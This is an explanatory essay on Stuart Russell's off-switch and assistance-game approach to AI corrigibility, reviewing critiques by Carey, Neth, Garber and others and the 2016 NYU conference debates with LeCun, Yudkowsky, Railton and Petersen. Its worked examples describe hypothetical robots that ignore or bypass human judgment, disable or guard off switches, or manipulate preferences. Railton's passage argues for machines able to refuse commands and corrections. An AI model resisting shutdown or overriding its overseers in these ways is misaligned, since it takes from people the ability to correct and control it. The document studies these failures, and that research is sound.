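Ivan Vendrov defended Russell's approach in *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, mainly by going through the one worked example in MIRI's article. He allowed that the approach might have other, unsolvable problems. In a comment on his post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained why the objection still matters to many people. Uncertainty doesn't keep a machine correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that eventually reaches the right answer. Many researchers think this is very difficult, and they wanted correctability as a safeguard in case the procedure fails.

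Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem strengthens Christiano's point by showing that the robot's starting assumptions determine which reward function it settles on, however much behaviour it sees. The off-switch theorem depends on those assumptions being correct, so it offers no protection if they are wrong.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The worked example shows how much harm a mistaken assumption can do. Suppose the designers overlook the possibility that the plan is worth −20, so the robot is certain it is worth +10. The human judges correctly 95% of the time. The robot calculates that deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so it acts. When the overlooked possibility is included, acting is worth only 4 and deferring is worth 7.4. The robot therefore ignores a good judge in the kind of situation for which people want an off switch.

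Carey, whose research MIRI supported, built a series of games around such errors. In one, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the disastrous case at +54. The faulty robot treats the human's instructions as evidence about her preferences, but it takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because it rates that action higher under every preference it considers. This leads to a loss of 50 in one case in twenty, or 2.5 on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall.

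Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to it, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down a robot that does anything else, which gives her 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works. Carey recommends combining a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately with a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks it should be feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. His examples don't show how common these errors would be, but an off switch is meant for cases in which something else has gone wrong, and a guarantee that assumes no errors doesn't cover many of those cases.

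The human's answers can also mislead a robot whose model is sound. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which a digital assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

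0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

The threshold is this low partly because Rob is so confident. In Russell's original version, the value lies between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18 if Alice makes no errors. With an error rate of ε, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, which is better than booking until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time. However, at any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will stop asking.

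Neth's example also shows a gap in the analogy with the value of information. Rob would never be worse off for hearing Alice's answer if it could then overrule her, but deferring means giving up that option. Even with that option, the underlying theorem guarantees this only for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it, and agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes do better by avoiding information.

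One reply is that if Alice's answers are unreliable, Rob is right not to ask her. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But writing down the right initial beliefs about people's values is presumably as hard as writing down the values themselves, and Russell's proposal was meant to avoid having to do that. Neth sees a dilemma for provably beneficial AI in general. Strong assumptions allow interesting theorems that may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply more widely but allow little to be proved. He says researchers may still find assumptions in between.

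### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

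| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75, the highest the two can reach without talking.

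If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without loss. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer, like a fully updated robot. Between these extremes, measures that seem likely to help can make the assistant defer less often. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, in which the assistant defers less often if the human is told exactly which version she has. In other games, adding one more message to those the assistant can send has the same effect. But an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

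Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant's behaviour may not be harmless, even though it is the best possible for the human in these games, because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what she cares about. In that case, she could still want the final say. They don't know how often such situations arise in practice, and their games last only one round.

All these versions of the game assume the machine is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a machine as a difficult open problem and instead offers a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the setting of Garber and colleagues but adds separate rewards and penalties to the assistant's objective, and proves that with these the assistant remains corrigible even when it has private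 information. Both approaches build acceptance of correction into the objective, whereas Russell hoped it would follow from uncertainty about what people want.

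## The objections Russell answered and the other speakers' views

Russell said in his abstract that he would consider the arguments of those who saw no need to change course. His May 2016 slides list nine such arguments under the heading "Reasons not to pay attention", each with a short answer. His January 2017 slides repeat all nine and add a tenth, that mentioning risks might be bad for funding, so he very probably used most of this material at NYU. Five of the arguments matter most because any one of them, if sound, would make his proposal unnecessary or at least premature.

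### Five arguments for carrying on as before

One objection is that machines more capable than people will never exist. Russell replied with the example of Ernest Rutherford, a physicist who told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that something is impossible, but not that it will happen, since experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that went on to fail. Russell needs only the weaker conclusion, because a fair chance of such machines is reason enough to care about their objectives. The objection was also easier to make in 2016. According to Scientific American, Gary Marcus told the NYU conference that any teenager could tell the good guys from the bad guys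 in a film but a computer couldn't, though language models now do this easily.

Others said it was too soon to worry. Russell asked when people should start worrying if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2066. The answer is the date of impact minus the time it takes to build a defence. Nobody knows either figure for AI, which favours an early start if starting late would be far worse than starting early. But early work on AI may address the wrong kind of machine, whereas an asteroid stays the same while people prepare for it. For example, researchers developed assistance games for agents with explicit reward functions and have only begun to adapt them to language models.

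Russell had a better answer to a similar objection, that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He compared AI development to spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. This answer doesn't depend on a forecast, because people who are already funding the move should already be funding a way to breathe there.

A third suggestion was to leave explicit goals out of AI systems. Russell replied that we need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel. The metaphor only works if a machine without a stated goal would still be heading somewhere. That is reasonable, since any program that chooses between actions will favour some outcomes over others. An unstated goal is also harder to check. But Russell was closer to this suggestion than his reply implies. On both sets of slides, his solution to the off-switch problem is that the robot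 "isn't given an objective". The robot does have an objective, to realise human values, but nobody writes down what those values are.

Russell told people who expected human-AI teams to take care of the problem that value misalignment precludes teamwork. This is too strong, since employers and employees want different things and still work together. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, points out that people also deal with governments and corporations, which have their own goals and abilities no individual can match. People do this through negotiation, contracts and institutions that keep such bodies in check, though Railton calls this a work in progress. Teamwork with a misaligned machine may therefore be possible while people have some power over it. Russell's reply is sound for the machines he had in mind, over which people would have no power.

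The last of the five objections is that people can just switch the machine off. Russell's answer on his slides was "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". The coffee argument supports this answer for a machine that has a fixed objective and can foresee the switch and prevent its use. An off switch is still a good safeguard on a machine that can't do these things, but people might not notice when a machine becomes able to. John Horgan, Scientific American's columnist, enjoyed a moment at the conference when a Wi-Fi message repeatedly covered Yudkowsky's slides as he described the difficulty of shutting down a superintelligence. A technician needed only a couple of keystrokes to remove the message, but it had no objective that depended on staying on the screen.

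### LeCun's case against fear

The day before Russell's talk, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, gave a talk called "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" NYU's programme lists the title without an abstract. According to Horgan, LeCun said at the conference that even the much-praised deep-learning programs couldn't really learn on their own, because they needed people to tell them whether they were right. LeCun's answer to the question in his title has to be inferred from what he said elsewhere at the time.

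Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post from that February in which LeCun compared building a robot that takes over the world to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He said in Quora answers, reported in City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, that a threat to humanity's existence wasn't impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He thought the will to dominate was a human trait that machines would have no reason to share. If a dangerous AI did appear, he said, people could build a second one specifically to destroy it, and the specialized AI would win if both had equal computing resources.

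Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, replied that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines. He quoted a passage in which Russell puts the Midas problem mathematically. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to leave pedestrians more room than it must to avoid slowing down. Its designers don't have to be very stupid for this to happen, because forgetting one variable is enough.

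By January 2017 LeCun and Russell were closer than this suggests. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) proposed giving a machine an objective that combines a hardwired "safeguard" that never changes with an estimate of its human trainers' values, learned by inverse reinforcement learning. He noted on the slide that, "for once," he was "agreeing with" Russell. He had adopted Russell's third idea, learning values from behaviour, but his slides don't include the second, that the machine should remain uncertain about those values. Without that uncertainty, the machine would act on a single best guess and have no reason to defer to people.

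Russell and LeCun debated this online in 2019, after LeCun (2019) claimed in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, that AI never needed to evolve and so has no survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. Russell used the coffee robot example again, this time adding a button that switches off the human who might stop the robot. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it any emotions or instincts. LeCun answered that designers would simply add a term to the objective to prevent this, much as they put brakes on cars.

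To illustrate their disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button raises the chance of delivering it from 0.9 to 1. Any penalty above 0.1 for pressing the button will then stop the robot, so LeCun is right that a simple term removes the danger in Russell's example. But the robot can still gain that 0.1 in any way the penalty doesn't cover. Zador suggested one when he argued that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he was trying to avoid that too.

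LeCun also argued that people could correct a bad objective once problems appeared. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right about Facebook, but the example doesn't settle the argument, because Facebook's software couldn't resist being changed and Russell worries about machines that could.

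Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested during the discussion that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio has since become much more worried. Fortune reports his warning that companies could cause human extinction by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. LeCun hadn't changed his view by June 2023, when he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023).

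### A strawberry on a plate

Yudkowsky thought the problem was harder than Russell did, while LeCun thought it was easier. Yudkowsky's abstract bears on Russell's proposal, though, like the other speakers' abstracts, it isn't a reply to him. Yudkowsky argued that it makes no difference who controls advanced AI unless someone first works out how to align it, and that alignment will be hard even if the designers choose a sensible task. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford five months earlier, Yudkowsky (2016) illustrated the difficulty by asking whether you could get an arbitrarily intelligent machine to move one strawberry safely onto a plate if you could formally specify its preferences.

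The task needs no theory of the good life, but doing it "safely" still requires ruling out every harmful way of making sure that the strawberry gets there and stays there. This is a problem for Russell too. He avoids listing what people want by making "whatever people want" the robot's objective, but engineers would still have to build a machine that actually pursues that objective. They probably can't do that if they can't build one that actually pursues the strawberry task.

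Yudkowsky also mentions the "optimizer's curse", which James Smith and Robert Winkler identified, in his notes for the NYU talk. Suppose a robot compares ten plans that are all worth 0 to people, and its estimate of each plan's value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 1.5. With a thousand such plans, the figure rises to about 3.2, though the chosen plan is still worth 0. A more capable machine considers more plans, so it is more likely to pick one because of an error in its estimates.

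A robot that uses Bayes' rule can correct for this by trusting very high estimates less. Russell's uncertain robot therefore has a defence that a machine with a fixed and faulty objective lacks. The defence works only if the robot starts with roughly the right beliefs about people's values and about its own errors. The off-switch theorem depends on much the same condition.

### Machines that learn to be good

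Two philosophers at the conference were more hopeful that machines could acquire ethics by learning. In his Friday talk, Peter Railton proposed asking how to build robots capable of moral learning, rather than how to build ethics into robots. According to his abstract, infants seem to learn language and cause and effect through general-purpose learning, without built-in modules for them. He suggested that people learn to evaluate actions in a similar way, with empathy playing a crucial part, and that machines might too.

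In his 2020 chapter in the book that grew out of the conference, Railton comes close to Russell's second idea. He thinks machines may need "an element of uncertainty" about their goals, so that they notice evidence of harm and stop to ask for advice. But he also wants them to be able to refuse some commands, as children of three or four will question a rule they think is harmful or unfair. Russell's robot might also ignore a toddler's order, but only for the sake of the human values it serves. Railton imagines independent agents that people would have to negotiate with. Such a machine could refuse to help a criminal, but it could also refuse a correction it mistakenly thought was wrong. Railton accepts that this has dangers, but thinks a highly capable machine that could never question its goals would be more dangerous.

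Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, went further. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), a draft from a month before the conference, has the same title as his talk and sets out the argument in full. It begins with the difficulty of specifying even a silly goal. If a machine is to make as many paperclips as possible, its goal would have to specify whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left to clip. Nobody could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. That seems impossible, because it would need a standard for judging whether it had the right goal, and that standard would then be its real goal.

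Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning that the machine's goals and beliefs should fit together. He illustrates this with Hortense, an invented character who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday but cares about it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. To save on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows she will try to cancel on the day, so she hires thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent would avoid this conflict by taking the goals of its future selves into account. Software can copy itself, which blurs the line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that the lines between a machine and its makers, and between its makers and everyone else, are just as blurred. A coherent machine would therefore try to reconcile everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

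The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from the machine to its makers. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet they use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen also admits that his argument would not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to write down. He put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, which is what six independent steps would give if each were 82% likely to be right. So even on his own estimate, people would be unwise to rely on this happening. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) calls the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold" and says that designing machines to learn human values seems like the best hope.

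Russell's approach avoids the puzzle about learning a final goal. The 2020 paper explains how with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine's beliefs about what the envelope contains can change while its goal stays the same. In Russell's version, the machine's goal is to realise human values, and people's behaviour provides clues to what those values are. The designers have to make sure that the machine is trying to learn the right values, whereas Petersen hoped that a machine could arrive at ethics without being directed to it.

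### Which values, and whose?

Wendell Wallach, a Yale bioethicist who had co-written an early book on machine ethics, objected to the term "value alignment". In his abstract, he wrote of "a concerted effort to discard the languages of ethics" and compared it to the Enlightenment's replacement of the word "soul" with "self". He conceded that moral philosophy had failed to produce a clear procedure for making decisions, but he wanted people to consider what they would lose before discarding its vocabulary.

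Wallach had probably already raised the subject with Russell in person. In a later talk for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he recalled going up to Russell the first time he heard him use the term. He told Russell that it sounded like a "bottom-up" approach to machine ethics, in which a machine learns morality from experience instead of applying a ready-made theory. By his account, Russell had no idea what Wallach meant. The conversation led to a joint project that brought together engineers and ethicists. Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* presented the findings in December 2018, after three years' work, so the conversation probably took place before the NYU conference.

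In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) develop the complaint into a proposal. They argue that utility functions and preferences have no ethical significance in themselves, and that advanced machines will be reliably safe only if they have something like virtue or moral character. The first claim identifies a real gap in Russell's model. A reward function can record that someone enjoys humiliating a colleague, but nothing in the mathematics marks this as a preference the robot shouldn't serve. Russell describes humans as "nasty" in his slides, but his three ideas don't specify what the robot should do about it. The proposal about virtue is harder to assess. A virtuous machine might well be safe, but the proposal gives engineers no equivalent of Russell's inequality for testing whether a machine is virtuous.

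According to Horgan, Wallach also worried that AI would reflect the biases of the engineers who build it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel warned from the audience that thousands of years of inquiry into ethics had produced profound disagreement, and Horgan concluded that automating ethics might prove elusive. Russell's robot doesn't need a correct ethical theory, which partly answers this objection. But the basic assistance game includes only one human, and disagreement between people becomes a problem when a second is added.

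Suppose a plan is worth +10 to Ann and −6 to Ben. If the robot adds up the values, it gets +4 and goes ahead. If it has to leave everyone better off, it does nothing, and in a large population it would hardly ever do anything. If every number in Ben's reward function were twice as large, his best choices would be the same, but the plan would be worth −12 to him and the total would be −2. A robot that adds up values therefore can't tell from Ben's choices alone whether to go ahead. It needs a rule for comparing one person's gains with another's, and choosing that rule is an ethical decision. Russell acknowledges in his slides that people are "heterogeneous" but doesn't offer such a rule there.

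Yudkowsky's notes refer to a different way to handle disagreement, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. A machine would do what nearly everyone would agree they wanted if they knew everything the AI knew and could think as fast. Someone who wants revenge might stop wanting it after learning the whole story, and this machine would act on what he would want then. Russell's robot instead starts from the values a person's behaviour reveals now. Extrapolation assumes that people's wishes would converge as they learned more, which the long history of disagreement Nagel described gives some reason to doubt. Yudkowsky recommended it only for "the second AI ever built", and only if its builders were very confident that they could align a machine with such a complicated target.

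Meia Chita-Tegmark and Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, asked what people should want. In their short abstract they promised contrasting answers from psychology and physics but gave neither. They also raised the possibility of influencing our descendants' goals. The basic assistance game leaves this out because it treats the human's reward function as fixed. A machine that could change what people want might find it easier to make them want what they already have. Russell's slides end with related questions, including whether this work will "make us better people". In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he named manipulating people's preferences as a harm that is very hard to measure or tax, and suggested that machines should leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.
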